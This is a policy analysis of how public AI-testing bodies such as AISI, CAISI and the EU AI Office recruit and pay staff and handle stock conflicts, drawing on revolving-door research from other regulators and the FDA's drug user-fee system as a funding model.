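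Stock also affects when people are willing to leave. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on Coxon, an Anthropic employee who resigned over safety after four months. By Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff own none of their stock until they have worked there for six months, so resigning meant giving it all up. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably collected their stock.

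A public body may therefore do best to hire people who have already made their money, but these people also have the most awkward investments. CAISI's staff have to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Recruits who keep their stock in AI companies have an obvious conflict of interest, while those who sell give up any later gains. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold an early stake in Anthropic and called the choice "expensive".

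### Why AISI grew faster than the AI Office

AISI's top salary for ordinary staff is within about $2,000 of the US federal cap. Even so, AISI has hired many people who turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some of them call a "tour of duty" in government, according to the New York Times. It also attracts people early in their careers, such as Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. He leads its red team, which attacks models' safeguards. Pay is generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so AISI's offer compares better with local alternatives than CAISI's does. But that can't be the whole explanation, since neither institute could come close to matching a multimillion-dollar package.

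Transformer reported that AISI employed around 250 people by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. (The New York Times' later count of roughly 100 employees probably covers only technical staff.) A few weeks later, the AI Office, which launched in 2024, had a little over 125 people and more than a hundred legal responsibilities.

Money accounts for part of the difference. AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. AISI could also hire from almost anywhere, while the Commission requires its staff to be EU citizens and is under pressure to balance all 27 nationalities. "The pool of European nationality AI talent is very small," Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer. Many people in that pool have moved to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

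The work at AISI also differs from the work at the AI Office. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, pointed out that many of AISI's staff can concentrate entirely on advanced models because they don't have a law to enforce. In its job adverts, AISI emphasises access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines and the chance to publish. Until August 2026 the AI Office had no power to demand access to a model, so it could not promise recruits the same work. Its new powers may make it more attractive to researchers, although a good part of the job will still be reading companies' documents.

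AISI can't offer recruits access to the companies' newest training methods, because the companies don't tell it how they train their models. A researcher who leaves a company for the institute loses that access immediately, and after a few years may know less about how frontier models work than a former colleague who stayed. This is a reason to welcome some turnover, since new arrivals bring recent knowledge.

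Hogarth credits AISI's set-up, which freed it from much of the usual government bureaucracy and let it act like a start-up. But NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, also calls CAISI "a startup within government". So AISI's advantage is more likely to come from its particular exemptions, such as the technical allowance and the open nationality policy, and from having had the money to use them.

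The two European bodies also recruit from each other. Judging by their public LinkedIn posts, at least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, and one of the AI Office's early safety hires, Friederike Grosse-Holz, had come from AISI. These numbers are small, but losing two people is noticeable in a safety unit of about 40.

AISI's growth has since slowed. It had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and "over 100" in July 2026, so it may have added as few as a dozen in a year. The cause may be its flat budget, people leaving, or a lack of good candidates. If money was the limit, growth should pick up with the £120 million that the Treasury announced in October. AISI also has an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

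### Slow hiring and short stays

Uuk told Transformer that the AI Office takes several months to hire someone, and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty nine months after applications closed in December 2024, though the office has since filled it. In September 2025 the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. It had just over 140 the following spring, and had passed 160 by August 2026.

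The number of vacant posts depends on how long hiring takes and how long people stay. If each post takes four months to fill and people stay for two years, a post is vacant for four months out of every 28. A body with 100 technical posts would then have about 14 vacancies at any time. If people stayed for four years instead, it would have about eight. If they still stayed for two years but hiring took six weeks, it would have about six. Faster hiring can therefore reduce vacancies at least as much as doubling the length of stay, and it doesn't require the government to compete with companies' stock options. However, it doesn't reduce the knowledge lost each time someone leaves.

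Security clearance adds to the delay. AISI requires a level of clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. Its nationality policy is otherwise open, so a foreign researcher may be eligible for the job but struggle to get the clearance. AISI sponsors new staff through the clearance process. Applicants also complete a take-home test and four interviews.

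CAISI's rules are stricter in some ways. Job sites list at least one of its posts as open only to US citizens. Applicants must pass a drug test, and men must have registered for the military draft. Applicants must also show experience in "customer service", one of four general skills the government requires for all its information technology jobs. A degree can't substitute for the required work experience. Direct-hire authority removes the ranking of applicants, but all these requirements still apply.

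New staff at CAISI may also have to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". That decision depends partly on the needs of an agency whose direction keeps changing, so the trial year is a serious risk for someone with a mortgage and a secure job at a company. The appointment can run for up to four years without a new hiring competition, a limit that hardly matters to a young researcher who wants two years in government.

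### Who runs CAISI?

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In spring, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. While Burns was completing his paperwork, the department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. An official said the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

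Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI while still running the rest of NIST, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. The center still had no permanent leader in November.

The planned move of three senior officials to the White House would take more experience out of the center. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to an account relayed by Reuters. The government would keep their expertise if they continued to work on evaluations, but a center that press reports call "tiny" can't easily spare three senior people, and those who remain would have fewer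 colleagues to learn from.

The Burns episode may also have put off other candidates. A researcher thinking of leaving a company for CAISI now has to consider that the offer could disappear before they start. AISI pays about the same, so CAISI's instability and much smaller budget are probably better explanations than salary for why it has stayed so much smaller.

### What would higher pay cost?

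Congress has exempted some agencies from the General Schedule. The federal bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets, set their own pay scales. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines, hire scientists outside the normal process and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000. These exemptions are useful precedents, but the bank regulators have still had shortages of examiners despite better pay.

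If an industry package is worth $1 million, the low end of Transformer's range, paying 100 technical staff half that much would cost Congress an extra $30.3 million a year. Each would earn $500,000, which is $302,800 above the federal cap of $197,200. The table compares this extra cost with that of other possible ceilings and with IFP's $84 million budget for an equipped CAISI. All rows assume that staff now earn the cap.

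| New salary | Basis | Extra per post | Extra for 100 posts | Share of $84m budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $228,000 | Ceiling for senior federal scientists | $30,800 | $3.1m | 4% |
| $400,000 | Ceiling under the FDA's authority | $202,800 | $20.3m | 24% |
| $500,000 | Half of a $1m package | $302,800 | $30.3m | 36% |
| $1,000,000 | Half of a $2m package | $802,800 | $80.3m | 96% |

These figures cover salary only. Office costs don't rise with pay, so if the government paid the difference as an allowance outside the pension, as AISI does, the total would be close to $30.3 million. If every other cost rose in proportion to salary, IFP's multiplier of 1.8 would bring the total to $54.5 million.

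The government can afford these salaries, but justifying them politically would be harder. A cabinet secretary's salary is $253,100 on OPM's official pay scale, so each of these testers would earn about twice as much as the head of their department. Other NIST scientists, whose laboratories the administration wants to cut, would also have reason to object.

There is little evidence that a raise of this size would bring in many more people. Those who join AISI already accept a pay cut of 80% or more, and someone who refuses to do so for a salary of $197,200 might also refuse to give up half of a $1 million package. Higher pay would probably do more to keep people, especially after two or three years, when a tour of duty starts to feel long and staff have skills that the companies want. Some will leave for industry anyway, which raises the separate question of whether the prospect of those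 jobs makes officials gentler with those companies.

A cheaper version would pay $500,000 each to the 20 people hardest to replace, at an extra cost of about $6 million. AISI's allowances suggest that even modest sums can matter. The mid-level allowance averages about £48,000, so 100 of them would cost £4.8 million a year, roughly 7% of the institute's budget.

### Borrowed staff and outside experts

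A government can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, state governments and some nonprofits can lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable by up to two more. The lender can keep paying its usual salary while the agency reimburses some or all of it, so borrowed staff can earn more than the federal pay scale allows. Private companies can't take part, so CAISI can't use the Act to borrow staff directly from the companies that build frontier models. IFP lists these loans among several "piecemeal" measures that would not be enough even for its limited version of the center.

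Fellowships could bring in younger researchers. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation to run large fellowship programmes with money from industry and philanthropists. That money would be more flexible than an appropriation, but AI companies could end up helping to pay the people who test their models. To limit their influence, the foundation could refuse their donations or keep donors out of the selection of fellows.

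NIST already brings in researchers through universities under its PREP programme. One recent post, *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)*, involves work on AI standards and pays $60,000 to $120,000. That salary might suit someone just out of a doctorate, but not an experienced engineer with an offer from a company.

The Energy Department's national laboratories are a better source of some skills. Contractors run most of them, so their scientists are not on the General Schedule. Many of these scientists already hold clearances and know about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, knowledge that CAISI would find very hard to build itself. But the laboratories have fewer people who specialise in getting the most out of a frontier model, so they could supply the chemist for a chemistry test more easily than the engineer who runs it.

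Expert panels are cheaper, since their members keep their other jobs. The AI Act requires the 60 members of the AI Office's scientific panel to be independent of AI providers. This protects the panel's judgment but excludes anyone now working on a frontier model at a company. Panel members can warn the office about a risk or tell it that a company's evidence looks weak, but they can't spend three weeks attacking a model's safeguards, which requires full-time staff.

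NIST's rates for individual consultants are low. Its *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) sets a range of $484 to $630 a day for the most senior grade, and NIST suggests starting at the bottom unless the expert's private-sector salary justifies more. The top rate comes to about $164,000 over a full year, which is less than the cap for employees because the consultants' rates leave out the extra pay for expensive cities.

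Contracts with outside evaluators avoid the pay cap. A company such as Scale AI, which built the DualChem chemistry test with CAISI, can pay its staff market wages and start work without waiting for a federal hiring process. But the government still covers those wages through the contract price. IFP's budget for an equipped CAISI includes about $7 million a year for contracts and grants. At $1 million a person, that would pay for only seven people, before the contractor's overheads and profit.

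## Do officials who later join industry regulate it more gently?

Many people who join AISI temporarily will return to industry, most likely to the companies whose models they tested. Economists call this movement between a regulator and the firms it regulates the revolving door, and they have studied it among patent examiners, insurance commissioners, prosecutors and bank supervisors. Government testing of frontier AI is only about three years old, so the evidence on whether the revolving door biases officials has to come from those older fields.

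### What an official might do with a job in view

One theory is that officials go easy on a firm in the hope of a job there. The two sides don't need to make a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that officials can see whom the industry hired in the past and behave accordingly, which leaves nothing for a whistleblower to report. If the theory is right, officials should favour the particular firms that might hire them, especially when those firms are hiring.

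A rival theory predicts that officials who later leave for industry are stricter than colleagues who stay. If firms hire officials for their skill, an ambitious official has a reason to work hard and be tough, because a big case is a good way to show that skill to employers.

Officials might also favour complicated rules because firms will pay for people who understand them. Economists call this regulatory schooling. If this happens, officials would leave for industry most often when enforcement is intense, and the harm would be needlessly complex rules rather than lenient enforcement.

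People who move from industry into government raise a similar question. They bring expertise, but they may also bring sympathy for their old employer.

### Where officials favoured future employers

The most detailed evidence that officials favour their future employers comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Within each technical specialty, the office assigns applications roughly at random, so examiners can't pick the easy ones. Examiners who later joined a law firm had granted that firm 12.6% to 17.6% more patents than they granted other firms. The 12.6% estimate adjusts for how readily each examiner usually granted patents and how often each firm's applications usually succeeded.

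These examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as the one that eventually hired them. They favoured these firms most in years when firms were hiring. They also favoured firms near their old universities, where examiners often look for work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. Patents granted to a future employer later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker applications.

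Credit analysts work for private rating agencies, but like regulators, they judge firms that may later hire them. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join, but not those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

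*The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) followed the careers of 271 insurance commissioners, who head the state agencies that check whether insurers can pay their claims. More than a third later worked in the industry. While in office, these commissioners carried out 9% fewer financial examinations a year than the others, and their examinations were 7% less likely to make an insurer correct its accounts. They were also 13.6% less likely to order an early examination, the kind a commissioner uses when an insurer looks troubled, which counts against the possibility that they examined fewer insurers but chose them better.

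These commissioners ordered more examinations in the year before they left, but the results were still mild. Tenekedjieva interprets this as the commissioners introducing themselves to potential employers. Judging a regulator by its number of inspections, or a testing body by its number of evaluations, can therefore be misleading.

Twelve states changed their rules on commissioners' later jobs a total of 14 times during the study. When the rules tightened, commissioners who later joined the industry became stricter. This suggests the prospect of a job was affecting their decisions. If the industry had simply been attracting people who were lenient by nature, tighter rules should have made little difference.

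### Where the prospect of a job made officials tougher

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Comparing a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialisation with one at the median, the lawyer's earlier cases brought 28% more in damages. The SEC was also more likely to charge the chief executive.

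The study could not cover cases the SEC decided not to bring, where a favour would be easiest to hide. It also found weaker enforcement on some measures among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The lawyers' new employers were law firms rather than the companies they had sued, and a defence firm has little reason to resent a prosecutor who was hard on another firm's client.

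Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both toughness and favouritism among analysts at the rating agency Moody's. She linked 245 analysts to 24,406 ratings and measured accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later had to correct those ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. The prospect of such a job also seems to have made analysts work harder. Kempf estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

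Rating a bank's deals generously raised an analyst's chance of getting a job at that bank, but being generous in general did not help an analyst get hired. According to ProMarket, Kempf argues that analysts rarely rate a future employer before they move, so the gain in accuracy may matter more overall.

The evidence from banking is less direct. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used about 35,000 online CVs to track people moving in and out of American bank regulators. More people left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which fits regulatory schooling better than a trade of leniency for jobs. But the study didn't look at how individual officials treated particular banks. Banks under pressure may need more people who understand the rules, whether or not those people had been strict as regulators. The researchers call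 their test somewhat naive.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives. After a hire, the firm-specific part of the firm's share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of the average, which is consistent with firms hiring these people to manage risk. The paper found little sign of lighter enforcement in the two years before or after the hire, though its data covered only public penalties. It concluded that any favours were "not flagrant".

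Findings on officials who come from industry are also mixed. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research in which regulators favoured their former employers, but less over time.

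### What a count of departures can't show

Two doctors, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*.

This doesn't show that the 15 were lenient. All of the theories above predict that reviewers will leave for industry, and we would expect it anyway because drug companies employ many of the people who can assess a cancer drug. To detect bias, the researchers would have had to compare how the 15 treated their future employers' drugs with how they treated other companies' drugs. Bien and Prasad did not report such a comparison, and their analysis found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's *From FDA to Industry*. Prasad was concerned about the incentive, since a reviewer who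 might want an industry job may be more inclined to be agreeable.

### Why do the results differ?

The studies made different comparisons, and this accounts for much of the disagreement.

| Officials | Later employers | What the researchers compared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Law firms that file patents | An examiner's decisions on the future employer and on other firms | Favour | Tabakovic and Wollmann |
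| Credit analysts | Companies they rated | Their ratings and other agencies' ratings | Favour toward the future employer only | Cornaggia and colleagues |
| Credit analysts | Investment banks | Analysts with better and worse job prospects | More accurate overall, with some favour toward particular banks | Kempf |
| Insurance commissioners | Insurers | Commissioners who joined the industry and those who did not | Laxer | Tenekedjieva |
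| SEC lawyers | Law firms | Lawyers who joined law firms and other SEC lawyers | Tougher | deHaan and colleagues |
| Bank regulators | Private sector | Departures in periods of heavy and light enforcement | More departures when enforcement was heavy | Lucca and colleagues |

Researchers who compared officials' treatment of their future employers with a suitable benchmark found that officials favoured those firms. Researchers who looked at the overall quality of officials' work mostly found that the good or tough officials got the industry jobs. Both can be true of the same official, who might work hard on every case and still be a little generous with the firm they hope to join.

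Insurance commissioners are the exception, since those who later joined the industry were laxer overall. Tenekedjieva suggests this is because states regulate insurance, and state regulators tend to be more lenient than federal ones. The number of potential employers may also matter. A commissioner who wants to work in insurance has a reason to please almost every large firm they supervise, and the leniency was greater toward large insurers, which are the most likely to hire a former commissioner.

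Officials can also do favours most easily when the firm can see them and outsiders can't. A prosecutor's results are public, so a tough prosecutor gets credit from everybody. A patent examiner's name is on the cover sheet sent to the law firm, but few other people notice it, and busy supervisors often approve junior examiners' work without much checking.

Outcomes are easier to check in some fields than in others. Researchers can, for example, count a patent's later citations or see whether an agency had to correct a rating. When nobody can tell afterward what the right decision would have been, a biased official runs little risk of being caught, and a study that finds no bias is only weak evidence that there was none.

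### Would AI testers go easy on AI companies?

Frontier AI has very few large employers. A tester who has spent two years at AISI may have worked on models from every company likely to make them a generous job offer. As with the insurance commissioners, it would then be hard to tell whether the tester was favouring a future employer or the industry as a whole.

The risk depends on the job, however. Members of AISI's red team have good reason to be tough, because breaking a new model's safeguards in six hours demonstrates a skill that AI companies want to hire for. Their incentives look a lot like those of the SEC's trial lawyers.

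Staff who judge a company's safety case or decide when to stop testing a model can more easily be lenient. If a manager stops an evaluation after two days when ten would have found a flaw, the report will look much like a report on a safe model. The company may know from its logs how thoroughly the testers worked, but the public usually won't, because AISI keeps much of its research private and CAISI has stopped publishing its own.

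Most of the documented moves so far have been from companies to public testers, including the former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who now lead AISI, but some have gone the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither move is evidence that an official favoured industry while in office, for the same reason that Bien and Prasad's count isn't.

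Collin Burns's brief appointment as head of CAISI shows that past work in industry can also count against an official. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns had completed the paperwork and started work on a Monday, and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" that same month, according to Fortune (2026).

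The officials may have worried that Burns would be soft on Anthropic, or they may have objected to the company itself. A former employee of a company on better terms with the White House might have kept the job. Rules about past employment protect a tester's independence only if they apply to every company equally. Otherwise, a government can use them as an excuse to remove people it dislikes.

### Shares are a more immediate conflict

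An official who owns stock in an AI company has a more immediate financial interest in its success than one who might work there later. Fortune put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in June 2026. At that valuation, an early employee who held $100,000 of stock at the start of 2023 would now have about $24 million before dilution. If that employee joined CAISI and kept the stock, a test result that changed Anthropic's valuation by 1% would change the value of their stock by about $240,000, more than a year's pay at the federal cap.

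The conflict also affects how a shareholder treats the company's rivals. A tester with Anthropic stock might gain if OpenAI had to delay a model, so staying out of Anthropic's evaluations would not fully remove the conflict.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic before receiving any of his stock, told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Most people who leave an AI company after several years would still gain from a rise in its valuation.

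US law already makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that would affect their financial interests, unless they have a waiver or exemption. New staff with AI stock therefore generally have to sell it or stay out of the work. At a body that exists to test AI companies, selling is the only practical choice for most technical staff. Ian Hogarth sold his AI stock when he became AISI's chair.

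Selling stock in a private company can be slow because the owner may need the company's permission as well as a buyer. Anthropic has filed for a public listing, which should eventually make this easier. The US government can let employees postpone the tax on a required sale if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. They would still give up any later rise in the stock, which could cost some candidates more than the cut in salary.

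### Recusal and rotation

Officials can also recuse themselves from decisions about a particular company. If favouritism toward a former employer fades, a recusal of a year or two should prevent much of it. But a researcher who has just left OpenAI may know more about OpenAI's models than anyone else on the team, and the regulator would lose that knowledge while it was most current.

Recusal is less effective at preventing favouritism toward future employers. US law requires federal employees to step aside from matters affecting a company once they start negotiating for a job there. The patent examiners favoured firms that were only potential employers, so a rule that takes effect when job talks begin would come too late to prevent this.

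Rotating staff so that nobody tests the same company's models every time might prevent friendships from forming, but it would do little to reduce the influence of job prospects when all the companies are potential employers. The patent office already assigns applications almost at random, and its examiners still favoured their future employers. Random assignment does make bias easier to detect, because nobody can explain a strange pattern by saying that some examiners had easier cases.

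### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period restricts what officials can do for a set time after they leave. American rules ban former officials for life from representing a company in a specific matter they worked on in government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. Officials also face a two-year ban covering a wider range of matters. But most federal rules restrict lobbying and similar contact with the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) explains, and don't stop former officials from taking jobs in the industry.

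A CAISI engineer could therefore finish testing a company's model on Friday and start building that company's next one on Monday. The rules would matter if the new job involved arguing with CAISI about test results, but most engineers would never need to do that.

The EU's rules go further in principle. EU staff must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job is related to their work in their last three years there, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions.

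Stricter rules can change who joins government and how far they want to rise. US government officials above a certain level of base pay can't contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after they leave. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found salaries clustered just below that threshold in 33 agencies. It estimates that 49% of staff in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up an average of $6,400 a year to stay below the threshold. These people had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues early on, but accepted fewer promotions as they approached the threshold. *Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching) found that congressional staff kept their pay below a similar threshold.

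For 2026 the federal threshold is about $197,200 in base pay, excluding the supplement for expensive cities. Ordinary CAISI staff earn well below it. Senior scientific posts, which IFP recommends for team leads, can pay up to $228,000, with no city supplement. A team lead at that maximum could stay free to deal with CAISI after leaving by taking about $31,000 less. A pay rise meant to keep senior people could therefore limit their dealings with CAISI after they leave, which someone planning a career in AI policy would dislike.

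The one-year ban seems to affect behaviour. The SEC was exempt until the end of 2013, and once the ban applied, SEC lawyers paid above the threshold brought more enforcement actions. But in a model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to their data, extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of government workers by 0.13%. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their pay below the threshold. A rule that barred testers from working for AI companies at all would presumably have much larger effects, both good and bad.

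Evidence from the states suggests that revolving-door laws may have bad effects. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise and served shorter terms, though fewer of them went on to private-sector jobs, as intended. Consumers seem to have gained little. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, found that the laws held down industrial electricity prices only temporarily.

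A loss of expertise would be especially damaging in AI testing, because a tester who lacks the skill to find a flaw will write much the same report as one who doesn't want to find it. AISI also recruits people who see government work as a temporary period of service, and many of them would reconsider joining if they couldn't return to their field afterward.

Kempf expects a broad ban to reduce analysts' effort more than one that covers only firms they have recently rated. The narrower ban leaves plenty of other employers in finance, but a similar ban in frontier AI might rule out nearly every large developer, making it broad in practice.

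A cheaper option would be to limit the ban to people who make the final judgments and pay them while they wait. Suppose 100 technical staff earn the federal cap, stay for two years on average, and all leave for AI companies. Paying six months' salary to the 50 who leave each year would cost about $4.9 million, or 6% of IFP's budget for an equipped CAISI. Covering only the ten most senior, five of whom would leave each year, would cost about $0.5 million. Each would still receive around $400,000 less than in six months at an industry job paying $1 million a year, so even this version would put some candidates off.

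### Checking the work

Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that stronger oversight inside agencies may do more than longer bans. For an AI tester, this could mean having a second team repeat some evaluations without knowing the first team's results. Repeating a fifth of them would take about eight people on top of the 39 in IFP's plan who monitor the field and run evaluations. At IFP's cost per post, that is roughly $3.6 million a year. Without enough time to do the job properly, the second team would end up approving work the way busy patent supervisors do.

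The body could also record who ran each evaluation, how long they spent on it and how much computing power they used, then compare their findings with flaws that outsiders discover after release. This would catch honest mistakes as well as favours, and it wouldn't restrict anyone's career. But it would take a long time to reveal a pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann had data on about a million patent applications, while AISI had tested just over 30 models by July 2026. With so few models, a body would have to rely on repeating individual tests to find a biased result.

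## What did company fees do to drug review?

American drug companies have helped pay for the review of their own products since 1993. That year, their fees covered 7% of the cost of the FDA's drug-review programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By fiscal 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Researchers have therefore had three decades to look for effects on the agency's speed and judgment.

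In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a drug, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. AIDS activists had protested at the agency's headquarters over the wait for new drugs, and companies were losing months of patent-protected sales. But the industry had long opposed fees because it expected the government to cut the agency's appropriation by the same amount, leaving reviews as slow as before.

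The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 met that objection by adding the fees to public money. Companies agreed to pay, and the FDA agreed to hire more reviewers and decide on applications by target dates. The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, which it has done six times.

### How the FDA works out the fee

A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug, or half the fee if approval doesn't require clinical data on safety or effectiveness. It also pays a programme fee every year for each approved prescription product, up to five per application. The FDA doesn't base either charge on the work a particular drug involves. It sets a revenue target, using a formula in the law, and divides that target among the companies it expects to pay. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out the calculation:

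| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base amount carried over from the year before | $1,434.4m |
| Inflation, at 5.03% | $72.2m |
| Hiring and keeping specialist staff | $4.0m |
| Growth in workload | $0 |
| New posts promised at the last renewal | $4.9m |
| Addition to reserves | $0 |
| Other costs of projects promised at the last renewal | $40.6m |
| Revenue target | $1,556.0m |

By law, application fees should bring in 20% of the target, or $311.2 million. The FDA divided this by 66.469, the average number of paying applications a year over ten years, to get $4,682,003 per application. (An application without clinical data counts as half.) The other 80%, spread over 2,815 products, came to $442,213 each. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the fees are slightly lower, at $4,600,753 per application and $416,857 per product, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

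Splitting the target between application fees and programme fees keeps the agency's income steady. Over the ten years in the average, the number of paying applications ranged from 45 to 82. If only 45 had arrived in 2026, the FDA would have lost about $100 million, or 6% of its target. If application fees had to cover the whole target, each would have been $23.4 million, and the same shortfall would have cut the agency's fee income by almost a third. In 2024, application fees came in 25% below their estimate, but programme fees came in 6% above theirs, so the total was almost exactly on target.

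The programme fee is closer to a levy than to a user fee. The FDA also pools all the money, so a reviewer's salary doesn't depend on any one application. In 2025 about 43% of applications, counted the same way, were exempt from fees, mostly because they were for rare diseases or came from small companies applying for the first time.

Fees and appropriations together paid for 5,153 staff-years of work on drug review in 2025. Fees covered about 80% of the payroll, or roughly 4,100 of them. The whole programme cost $341,000 per staff-year, including rent, contracts and shared services. IFP's model for an equipped CAISI comes to about $456,000 per post, which leaves some room for the higher salaries and computing that AI testing needs.

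### Protecting the public's share

Three conditions must hold each year before the FDA can collect and spend the fees. Its total appropriation must be at least as large as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. Congress must specify the amount of the fees in that year's appropriations act. And the agency must spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, also adjusted for inflation.

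These conditions give Congress a reason not to cut the FDA's appropriation below the minimum. If it did, the agency would also lose the right to collect well over $1 billion from companies. Drug reviews would slow down, and the companies would presumably complain loudly.

But the minimums rise only with inflation, and the programme has grown much faster. In 2025 the FDA had to spend at least $288 million of public money on drug review, only 16% of the programme's cost. It spent $399 million, so public spending on drug review could have fallen by more than a quarter without affecting the fees. The agency's total appropriation was $3.52 billion, more than twice the required $1.59 billion. The conditions stopped Congress from replacing public money with fees, but they let companies become the programme's main funders.

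Rules meant to protect the public's share of drug review funding can also hurt the rest of the agency. When Congress doesn't cover inflation and pay rises, the FDA may have to cut its other work to keep enough public money in drug review, according to its *Five-Year Financial Plan*. Those cuts could include food inspections, since the FDA also regulates food.

The FDA also still depends on Congress, even with the fees. The agency holds about $79 million that it collected between 1998 and 2009 above the amounts Congress had specified, and it doesn't know whether it will ever be able to spend that money. Congress has since changed the law so that the FDA can use any excess it collects. The law also requires the agency to build up at least ten weeks of reserves, which help it keep reviewing drugs if its appropriation lapses.

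### What the companies get in return

In return for the fees, the FDA promises to meet performance goals. In 2008, when researchers began arguing about the effects of these goals, the agency promised to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and aimed to decide on priority drugs within six. A refusal meets the goal as well as an approval does, and companies that pay $4.7 million still fairly often fail to get approval at the first attempt. Among applications filed in 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review, according to preliminary figures.

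The FDA negotiates the goals with industry before each renewal and writes them into a commitment letter. The public can comment, but Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies therefore influence how the agency works as well as how much they pay.

Patient and consumer groups have a weaker position. The FDA consults them in separate meetings. According to FDA minutes (2026), at one meeting in April 2026 the agency gave consumer groups an overview of the agreement it had already reached with industry, and they raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data. Patient and consumer groups also asked whether the FDA would publish its recommended changes to the law along with the commitment letter, according to other minutes. The agency said it would consider the request.

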